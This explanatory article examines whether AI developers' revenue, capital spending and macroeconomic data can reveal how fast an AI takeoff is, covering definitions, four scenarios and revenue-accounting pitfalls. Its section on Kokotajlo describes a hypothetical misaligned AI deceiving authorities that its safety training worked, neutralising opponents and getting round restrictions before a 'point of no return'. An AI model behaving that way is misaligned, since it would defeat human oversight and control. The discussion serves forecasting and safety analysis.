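# AI revenue, investment and macroeconomic data as evidence on takeoff speed

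## What takeoff speed is and which economic figures bear on it

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) moves from about human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers measure it by capability, meaning what AI systems can do, or by economic output, meaning how fast the world's production of goods and services grows as AI takes over more of the work. A fast takeoff takes months to about a year and gives little economic warning. A gradual takeoff takes several years or more, with large economic effects visible along the way. For most of the term's history, people argued about takeoff speed from analogy and theory, because AI barely registered in economic data. AI developers now earn and spend enough that the data may be useful evidence.

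### Measuring by capability and by output

A definition of takeoff speed based on capability needs a start and an end point. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from a roughly human-level system to one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) lists Bostrom's three speeds as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A six-month takeoff, which most people would now call fast, is moderate on that scale.

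Later definitions have more specific endpoints. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading developer's coding, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of its forecasters gave a 30% chance that takeoff takes under a year and a 60% chance that it takes under three. Tom Davidson, in the *Takeoff speeds report*, instead counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A task counts as automatable once firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of trying, even if no firm has tried.

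Output depends on what firms and governments do with AI, so output and capability can grow at different rates. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccines in a written debate with Christiano (2021). If AI cuts the design of a vaccine from a day to an hour, capability has risen sharply, but the trials, approvals and factories take as long as before, so output hardly rises. Davidson points out that output can also accelerate faster than capability, if more advanced systems spread through the economy with shorter delays than earlier ones did.

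### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The best-known definition of takeoff speed based on output comes from a 2018 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it. Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a year.

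A doubling time implies an annual growth rate. If output grows at a steady annual rate g and doubles in T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

| Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore means four years of growth at about six times the ordinary rate, followed by even faster growth. The world economy has not grown that fast in living memory. According to Davidson, world growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and last averaged more than 5% over five years in 1974.

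This is why the word "slow" can mislead. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that newcomers will think it means powerful AI is a long way off, when the people who use it often expect AI to transform the world sooner. "Gradual" is a slightly better term.

Davidson generalises Christiano's test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, the ratios are 3 and 4. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The historical record, as far as anyone can reconstruct it, is mostly on the slow side. The four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and the five since then have all had ratios below 2. The one plausible case above 4 is around the agricultural revolution. AI Impacts, a research group that looked for precedents, dates it to between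 10,000 and 4,000 BC.

### Why extreme growth may be a poor test

Several writers accept that AI progress might be gradual but reject Christiano's test. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, for example, describes a scenario in which government regulation keeps AI out of housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist for years without making everybody rich, and Christiano's definition would not count those years as a slow takeoff.

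Cost could have the same effect. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a human-level AI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. Such a system could matter enormously to whoever controls it but do little for the wider economy until its price fell. Output might then double over four years before it doubled in one. By that measure the takeoff would be slow, even though the decisive jump in capability had been sudden. Kokotajlo also argues that people could lose control over the outcome before growth accelerates at all.

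A third complaint is that AI starts as such a tiny share of the economy that even steady exponential growth in its output stays invisible in the total until near the end. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this case, and Christiano's reply gives a numerical example. In it, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of the two. AI output triples every year, while human output grows at 3%. The first one-year doubling begins when AI and human output are equal. If each is 100 at that point, the total grows from 200 to about 400 over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1 and human output was about 89. The total therefore grew from about 90 to 200 in the four years before the one-year doubling began, which is more than a doubling, so the takeoff was slow.

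If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only a third of human output, since 33 + 100 becomes 167 + 100. Over the preceding four years the total rose from 89 to 133, or about 50%, which is less than a doubling, so this takeoff is fast. The technology advances continuously in both cases, and only the growth rate differs. Takeoff becomes fast when AI output grows at a little more than a tripling each year.

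Christiano originally gave fast takeoff, by this definition, a 30% chance and raised it to 40–50% in the reply, with most of that probability close to the boundary between fast and slow. Christiano expects the real economy to change more gradually than the calculation suggests, partly because people and AI produce more together than separately, which brings the economic gains forward. A commenter on the same post thinks this effect is small enough to ignore, and would change sides if persuaded otherwise. Christiano would watch the revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely. If revenue only reaches tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is likely to be slow depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in the technology.

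So the definition is blunt, but statisticians already measure output, whereas nobody has a direct measure of the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate. Another reason Davidson keeps it as a secondary measure is that GDP tends to move with military power and technological progress.

### Why the speed matters

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers who worry that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe care about takeoff speed mainly because it determines how much time people would have to prevent one after the first clear sign of trouble.

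Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time to respond to early failures and fewer people paying attention to them. It also gives researchers less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which is probably when safety research is most useful. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses jailbreaks as an example. When users find a prompt that gets round a language model's safeguards, the developer fixes the flaw in the next version. Developers can keep doing this in a gradual takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to find every such flaw before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards.

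Takeoff speed also affects who ends up with power. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, traces much of the disagreement about AI risk to takeoff speed. If AI compresses centuries of weapons research into months, a country with a six-month lead may be able to impose its will on everyone else, but at closer to the ordinary pace of progress, that lead would amount to only about six months of ordinary research.

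Institutions might not use extra time well. During the Covid pandemic, Yudkowsky noted that governments facing an obvious emergency had not scrambled to build more vaccine factories, and he saw no reason to expect better with AI. Some of the people building AI are asking for the means to slow it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Negotiating and building such tools would presumably take years, which a fast takeoff would not allow. Even on the "slow" view, as Cotra describes it, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

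### The economic figures

Most of the economic evidence comes from six figures, which differ considerably in how soon they become available and how reliable their first readings are.

**Run-rate revenue** is a company's recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. A developer that takes in $5 billion in a month has a run rate of $60 billion, but if its revenue has been quadrupling each year, it took in only about $34 billion over the past twelve months. Private developers release run rates when they choose to, or the press obtains them. No auditor has to check them, and newer figures replace old ones without any formal revision.

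**Capital expenditure (capex)** is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI means mainly data centres and chips. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and data-centre owners: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. They are listed companies, so they report capex every quarter. Auditors check the annual accounts, and restatements are rare. The companies' forecasts of next year's spending are much less reliable.

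**Gross domestic product (GDP)** is the value of everything a country produces, and real GDP strips out price changes. The US figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). According to *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026), the agency publishes a first estimate about 30 days after each quarter ends, further estimates at 60 and 90 days, an update every autumn and a thorough overhaul roughly every five years. Between 2000 and 2024, the growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, between the first estimate and the third. The later overhauls change it more, and an earlier BEA note (2023) put the average gap between the first estimate and the latest one at 1.2 points. A revision of that size could hide an AI contribution of half a point to US growth, or create the appearance of one, but it would not matter for judging whether growth had reached 19%.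 The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank calculate world output by combining national figures, so their totals are subject to each country's delays and revisions.

**Labour productivity** is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes it quarterly, about five weeks after the quarter ends, and revises it about a month later. The revisions can be large. Ferreira (2026), in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025*, reported a cut in that quarter's growth from a preliminary 2.8% to 1.8%, and Quartz (2026) reported a cut from 0.8% to 0.3% for the following quarter. A 43-day government shutdown also delayed the figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute.

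A reader also has to check which growth rate a headline uses, because the same quarter can be described by several. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports quarterly changes as annualised rates, which show what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) uses the annualised rate, but productivity rose only about 0.9% over those three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the rise from the third quarter of the previous year.

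**Total factor productivity (TFP)** growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. It therefore excludes the gains in output per hour that an AI data-centre boom can produce by adding capital, even if nobody has found a better way of doing anything. *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reports that output in American private business grew 2.6% in 2025. Capital grew 2.7% and labour 1.1%, for a combined 1.7% when weighted by their importance in production. That leaves TFP growth of 0.8%, after rounding. The figure is annual and noisy. The St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows 3.9%, −1.1%, 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% for 2021 to 2025. BLS can also revise the figure as the underlying output and capital data change. Industry detail takes longer to appear, and in June 2026 the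 Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) was publishing 2023 results for individual manufacturing industries.

**The real interest rate** is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a ten-year bond pays 4.5% and investors expect 2.5% inflation, the real rate is 2%. The US Treasury publishes yields on its inflation-protected bonds every business day, and unlike GDP, they are not revised later. The real rate is useful because it reflects expectations about the future. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and firms that expect high returns want to borrow. Both push the rate up.

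### The S-curve of adoption

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve. A few people adopt early, then many do at once, and then growth levels off because most people who want the product have it. In the standard mathematical version, the logistic curve, the growth rate of adoption is proportional to the share of potential users who haven't yet adopted the technology. The growth rate is therefore 98% of its initial value at 2% adoption, half at 50%, and a tenth at 90%.

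The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so early data are very weak evidence of where the ceiling is. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading AI companies' combined revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and calculated that six more years of that growth would bring it to about $100 trillion, close to present world output. The group admits the extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, but gives it some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work and so might have a far higher ceiling.

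Revenue can also follow an S-curve when the technology isn't improving. If developers stopped improving their models tomorrow, sales could keep rising for years as more firms learned to use the existing ones, a process economists call diffusion. A new capability creates a new market with its own S-curve, and several such curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to what looks like one continuous exponential.

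## Stating in advance what fast and gradual scenarios predict

Economic data can distinguish a fast takeoff from a gradual one only where the two would produce different figures. Anyone using the data has to work out those differences before looking at it, because afterwards almost any figure fits either story. Suppose the growth of developers' revenue slows. A reader who expects a gradual takeoff can call this the upper part of an S-curve, and one who expects a crash can call it the start of the crash. A reader who expects a fast takeoff can suppose that developers have moved chips from serving customers to research because they think AI will soon be improving itself. *Dylan Patel* (2026), a conversation between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel, discusses such a shift.

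In *Paul Christiano* (2026), recorded in November, Dwarkesh Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. People who had not decided beforehand how they expected revenue to grow could give almost any answer.

Both sides of the older debate also held views that were hard to test in advance. Yudkowsky complained to Christiano in 2021 that gradualists could always look back and find an earlier system that foreshadowed the decisive one. But Yudkowsky himself expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, so no GDP figure published before then could count against him.

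Writing a forecast down helps only if the forecast is specific. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, was one of the most specific forecasts of its kind, yet in November 2026 two writers reached opposite verdicts on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that events were running several months ahead of the scenario. The evidence came from METR, an outside evaluator, which estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, judged that events were far behind the scenario, using OpenAI's and Google's data on how long a task their AI could complete in real research work, measured by the time a human would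 need. At an 80% success rate, *AI 2027* implied tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

Both could be right, since Mowshowitz compared the speed of progress and Naam compared the length of tasks. A usable prediction therefore has to specify the data series, the date and the value, and preferably give a probability under each scenario. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) includes predictions from Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that partly meet this standard. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone will be able to check these predictions, but neither is about the economy.

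### Four scenarios

A software feedback loop could take hold inside a few developers before the wider economy changes much. AI would do more and more of the research that improves AI, so progress would speed up even without more chips. Erdil describes the result as something like ten years of progress in six months and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that developers will fully automate AI research in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

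The scenario requires AI research to be fully automated and progress to then keep accelerating with the same amount of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. If research were automated but progress didn't keep accelerating, developers would get a one-off jump in capability and then need more chips again.

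Broad automation is a slower route to very fast growth. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued for it when both were at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If AI can do a worker's job, the economy can add workers as fast as it can build computers, and can invest what those workers produce in more computers. The gains come mainly from the number of AI workers and the range of jobs they do, and much less from research in a few laboratories. This expansion requires chips, power stations, factories and robots, so growth rises over years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This scenario is gradual by the standards of AI forecasting, but growth would still end up far above anything in the historical record.

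Others expect AI to be transformative but think that people and organisations will set the pace. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts opinion by how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles, because they assume superintelligence will remove them. Some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take the obstacles seriously but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, think too few people do, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to work from that position.

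Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. The researchers also ask whether regulators could accept more testing by computer simulation, or whether governments could redesign the approval process. If such obstacles limit how fast AI raises productivity, economic data become harder to interpret, because productivity could accelerate after a government changed a rule, even if AI capabilities had not improved.

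They also don't dismiss the software feedback loop. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Those tests covered only one generation of models, and the group plans to repeat them.

The word "normal" has caused some confusion about this position. Narayanan and Kapoor, who set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still transform an economy. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, locates the disagreement more clearly by separating three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence,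 and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues disagree most firmly with the third. Someone could accept the first two claims but reject the third, and would then expect takeoff to be fast in capability and gradual in output.

The remaining scenario is an investment boom that ends in a bust. Companies borrow to build data centres faster than customers' spending grows, lenders lose confidence, and capital spending falls sharply. Around 2000, many telecoms firms went bankrupt after laying far more fibre-optic cable than anyone yet needed, but internet use kept growing. Similarly, an AI bust would not show that AI was useless, but it would delay any takeoff that depends on more chips.

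A financial crisis would not necessarily be an AI bust. Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel discussed whether more than $10 trillion of AI capex by the end of the decade could raise interest rates so far that countries with little stake in AI go bankrupt. In that crisis, AI companies' borrowing would make credit more expensive for everyone else.

### What each scenario predicts

The entries below follow from the logic of each scenario, and its proponents might dispute some of them.

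| | Software feedback loop | Broad automation | Slow institutional change | Boom and bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Grows, but may slow if developers keep compute for research | Grows for many years, into the trillions of dollars | Grows unevenly as one industry after another adapts | Grows, then falls short of what lenders expected |
| Capex | High, but the loop can run on existing chips | Keeps rising and spreads to power, factories and robots | Rises, then levels off while owners wait for demand | Rises steeply, then drops within a year or two |
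| Productivity | Little change until after the leap in capability | Rises for several years running, in many industries | Weak at first, then stronger over a decade or more | Short lift from new equipment, little lasting TFP growth |
| GDP | Near trend, then possibly explosive | Growth climbs year after year, past 5% and beyond | Growth rises modestly and late | Lift from construction, then a slowdown or recession |
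| Real interest rates | Jump once investors believe in the loop, perhaps too late to be useful | Rise and stay high | Rise a little | Rise with borrowing, then fall |
| Order of events | Research speed, capability, then everything else | Revenue and capex together, then productivity, then GDP | Capability, revenue, reorganisation of firms, productivity, GDP | Capex, disappointing revenue, capex cuts, weaker GDP |

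The interest-rate row is the least certain, because rates depend on what investors expect, and investors may be wrong. If they foresaw broad automation, rates would rise years before productivity did. If they did not foresee a software feedback loop, rates would stay normal until the loop had begun.

The productivity row is also easy to misread. Firms had to go through costly reorganisation before they benefited from steam engines and electric motors, and a new technology of that kind can hold output down at first. A few years of weak productivity would therefore fit slow institutional change about as well as a bust.

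### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people can learn little from the GDP row about what they most need to know, which is when the point of no return will come. This is the point when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It need not look like a takeover, and could come when a developer releases a misaligned system, when it finishes training one, or even earlier.

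Kokotajlo doubts that anything apart from AI, such as fusion power or space mining, will accelerate world growth in the next twenty years. Faster growth would therefore result from certain AI capabilities, after a delay. The point of no return would also result from certain AI capabilities after a delay, but the capabilities and the length of the delay could be different. Anyone who relies on GDP for warning has to show that faster growth and the point of no return would come close together, and by default there is little reason to expect that.

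Kokotajlo then gives reasons why the point of no return could easily come before the economy speeds up. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to replace a great many workers, so it must cost less than they do, whereas a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a single very capable system. New products also need testing and factories, and have to compete with established firms, which takes years. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years.

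A misaligned AI might succeed without conquering anything, just by persuading the authorities that its safety training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Many respected people would already be telling the authorities the same thing. Rival governments might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that little of it reached the market.

The historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. The UK's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the precedent, which he had already warned against relying on too heavily.

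If the argument is right, doubling times are also a poor definition of takeoff speed. Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, people have seen smaller failures they can learn from, many are alarmed, AI systems differ from one another, no single project is far ahead, and the world has already become strange. Two scenarios show how much this definition can differ from one based on GDP.

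In one scenario, firms need several years to put each new AI system to work across the economy. Weaker systems generate huge revenues and everybody can see where things are heading, so the takeoff is slow in Kokotajlo's sense. Then a misaligned system passes the point of no return, and research accelerates so sharply that far stronger technology exists before the older inventions have spread. World growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at around 30%, which makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's test.

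The reverse case is Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour AI, which is too expensive to transform the economy at once. It soon neutralises its opponents but still has to acquire more chips and get round restrictions, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

These scenarios describe what could happen, and Kokotajlo says that growth might accelerate before the point of no return. They show that ordinary GDP growth is no reassurance. GDP can still be useful evidence, because if world growth rose to 10% and stayed there, hardly anything but AI could explain it.

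### What weaker systems should earn first

Kokotajlo's arguments did not persuade Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano thought slightly weaker but still very valuable AI would precede the strongest AI. He also expected AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so firms could use each version in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

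A related objection is that AI can be economically useful in many ways but can cause a point of no return in only a few, so some of the useful abilities ought to come first. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable economic acceleration might require AI to automate something like 30% of human tasks, and that by then it might well be able to do the few that matter for taking control. The disagreement depends on whether AI acquires the dangerous skills early or late relative to its other skills, and economic figures provide no direct evidence on that.

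In 2023, Christiano turned his argument for gradual takeoff into a calculation. On the gradual view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, they should earn less. Supporters of the fast view had not said how much less, so Christiano spread that view's probability evenly over the six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion.

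When revenue reaches $1 billion a year, it has climbed two of the six steps. Under the fast view, the chance of getting that far before takeoff was 4/6, while under the gradual view it was practically certain. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under the gradual view than under the fast view, is therefore 1 ÷ 4/6, or 1.5. It rises to 1 ÷ 2/6, or 3, at $100 billion and to 6 at $1 trillion. Someone who began with even odds would be 75% confident in the gradual view at $100 billion and 86% confident at $1 trillion.

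One critic objected that believing in a fast takeoff doesn't require any particular prediction about the revenue of today's AI systems. Christiano replied that it requires some ceiling on revenue, because takeoff would not be fast if weaker AI transformed the world first. But people who expect a fast takeoff can choose the ceiling, and someone who had always placed it between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would learn nothing from revenue of $100 billion.

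The critic also pointed out that translation alone was said to be a $60 billion industry, and that computers had clearly been able to do some of that work for decades. The critic argued that it should have been obvious AI would earn $1 billion, so reaching that level was hardly evidence. This seems right for small sums, but it gets less convincing as revenue approaches a trillion dollars, a level fewer people thought obvious in advance.

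Until a fast takeoff happens, the calculation can also only move towards the gradual view, because every rise in revenue counts for that view and nothing counts against it. Christiano accepts this as unavoidable, because if one person expects the world to end on a fixed date and another expects it to end at some random time before then, each day that passes without it ending favours the first person. But this means that revenue alone will tend to make people more confident in a gradual takeoff right up to the start of a fast one.

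High AI revenue does not refute Kokotajlo's argument either, because his scenario, in which growth leaps from 3% to 300%, includes very profitable weaker systems. High revenue is evidence against a takeoff that comes out of nowhere, such as one in which a few people in a basement build the decisive system. Revenue of $1 trillion a year would be about 1% of world output, so AI could earn that much while GDP growth looked ordinary. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies is a significantly better guide than GDP. Revenue has much of the same advantage because it can move long before GDP does.

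Patel records that in November 2026 Christiano gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. World output has not come close to doubling in the past four years. So if superintelligence arrived that soon and output then doubled within a year or two, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's 2018 test, even though weaker systems had earned a lot of money first.

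### Which observations separate the scenarios

For the first few years, all four scenarios predict rising revenue, record capex, a lift to GDP from building data centres, some upward pressure on interest rates from the borrowing, and productivity growth within its usual range. Even when these figures are striking, their likelihood ratios are close to 1, so they should barely change anyone's view of which scenario is under way.

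The software feedback loop is the hardest to detect from economic data. The most direct evidence would be research that keeps speeding up inside a developer whose compute supply stays roughly constant. Outsiders rarely see this, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The closest economic indicator is the share of compute that developers keep for research when customers would pay to use it. A large and rising share would be evidence for the loop, particularly if revenue slowed while prices stayed high. Falling prices would suggest weak demand instead.

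Under broad automation, TFP growth should rise in many industries at once for several years, and firms should adopt each new capability faster than the last. Under slow institutional change, gains should be large in a few areas such as software, with long delays wherever work depends on regulators, trials or reorganised firms. World growth averaging well above 5% for five years would strongly favour broad automation. Ordinary growth in 2027 and 2028 would be only weak evidence against it, because someone with Erdil's median of 2040 would mostly expect ordinary growth that early.

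The key figure for identifying a bust is revenue relative to capex. If companies cut capex because customers' payments no longer cover the cost of the data centres, that favours a bust over the other three scenarios. A cut caused by a shortage of electricity or chips does not, and such a shortage should raise the price of renting compute. If developers' revenue kept growing for years after the cut, the most likely explanation would be that institutions were changing slowly and investors had spent too early.

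## Measuring how fast AI developers' revenue is growing

All four scenarios predict rising revenue for the next few years, so the useful evidence is how fast it rises and whether the growth is slowing. Both are hard to establish. Anthropic's figures for 2026 imply annual growth rates from under twofold to more than 100-fold, depending on which months one compares.

Almost all the useful data concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is better documented because it filed to go public in October 2026 and had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures reach the public through investors and the press.

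### Run-rate or booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company earned over a stated period. It is more reliable than run-rate revenue, but for a fast-growing company it is always out of date. Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), but its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion. OpenAI similarly expected to book about $35 billion in 2026 and end the year with a run rate of about $70 billion, according to a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report (董, *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*).

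A revenue series can use either run rates or booked revenue, but mixing the two distorts growth. Anthropic's run rate for October 2026, $81 billion, is almost 18 times its booked revenue for 2025 but 9 times its run rate at the end of 2025.

Anthropic calculates its revenue run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to the filing as reported in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026). A 28-day window always contains four full weeks, so it avoids the variation in working days between calendar months. Usage charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

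But this method multiplies any unusual revenue in those 28 days by thirteen. Willison (2026) quotes an Axios item from May in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. If the story is true, one company's mistake added about $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate, which had been $30 billion in April.

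Anthropic warns that its run rate is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. The company also warns that the figure can include revenue from customers later found to have broken its usage policies.

Booked revenue provides a check on run-rate figures. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September. Each figure roughly reflects the preceding month's revenue, so steady growth would put August at about $68 billion, which is also the average for the quarter. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in those three months, or $67.8 billion annualized, which matches the run-rate average almost exactly.

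No such check exists yet for October's $81 billion run rate. If the rate stayed at that level through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion. Filed revenue well below that would mean October was unusual.

### Gross or net accounting

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model this way, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including whether it or the partner controls the relationship with the customer.

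Whether a company uses gross or net accounting usually makes little difference to its measured growth rate, as long as it doesn't change methods. The exception is when customers change how they buy. Suppose a cloud provider keeps $20 of every $100 spent through it, and all of a developer's customers switch from buying directly to buying through that provider. If they keep paying the same amount, the developer's revenue falls by a fifth under net accounting but doesn't change under gross accounting.

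Differences in how companies count revenue matter much more when comparing one company with another. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of July and was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills corrected the run rate to $50 billion. The higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so OpenAI's sales had been restated using Anthropic's method. The correction contributed to a fall in technology shares.

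*Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) instead reports that the *Financial Times* blamed a simple miscalculation. Mills's explanation is more convincing because it describes how the figure came about.

Taken at face value, successive reports would show OpenAI's revenue jumping from a little over $40 billion in August to $70 billion in September, then falling by $20 billion in just over a week. By OpenAI's own accounting, its revenue grew from a little over $40 billion to $50 billion.

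Booked revenue would have exposed the mismatch. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors it took in $10 billion that quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second. A run rate that climbed steadily by 70% over the quarter to $70 billion would have produced about $13.6 billion in revenue. A steady 70% climb to $50 billion would have produced about $9.7 billion, close to what OpenAI reported.

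The investors who tried to convert both companies' revenue to one method decided they did not have enough information to do it accurately, so the $70 billion is only a rough estimate of what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method.

### Filings and leaks

Audited annual accounts are the most reliable source. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, which makes them somewhat less reliable. The run rate in the same filing is less reliable still because it relies on internal data. Leaks are the least reliable, but their quality varies a great deal.

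On 14 October Anthropic told potential investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion. The figure leaked, and the *Financial Times*, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported it. It proved accurate, as the filing of 2 November put revenue at $16.956 billion, less than 1% higher. Wheatley noted at the time, however, that the *Financial Times*' source had not specified whether this was gross or net revenue. The matching reports did not settle that question, because all three outlets were describing what Anthropic had told investors.

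Once a company has settled on an accounting method, it has fairly little choice in how it calculates quarterly revenue. It has much more choice with a run rate, because someone has to decide which period to use, how to scale it up to a year and how to treat partner sales. A leaked run rate with no definition is therefore weak evidence of growth, even if the leaker was telling the truth.

A revenue series should record each figure's source, its definition, and the date it describes, which may be weeks before publication. A figure from a filing should replace a leaked figure for the same period, because adding it as a new point would show growth that never happened.

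### One company or the whole sector

Anthropic's revenue growth in early 2026 overstates the growth of AI revenue as a whole, because Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) therefore adds the two companies' revenues together.

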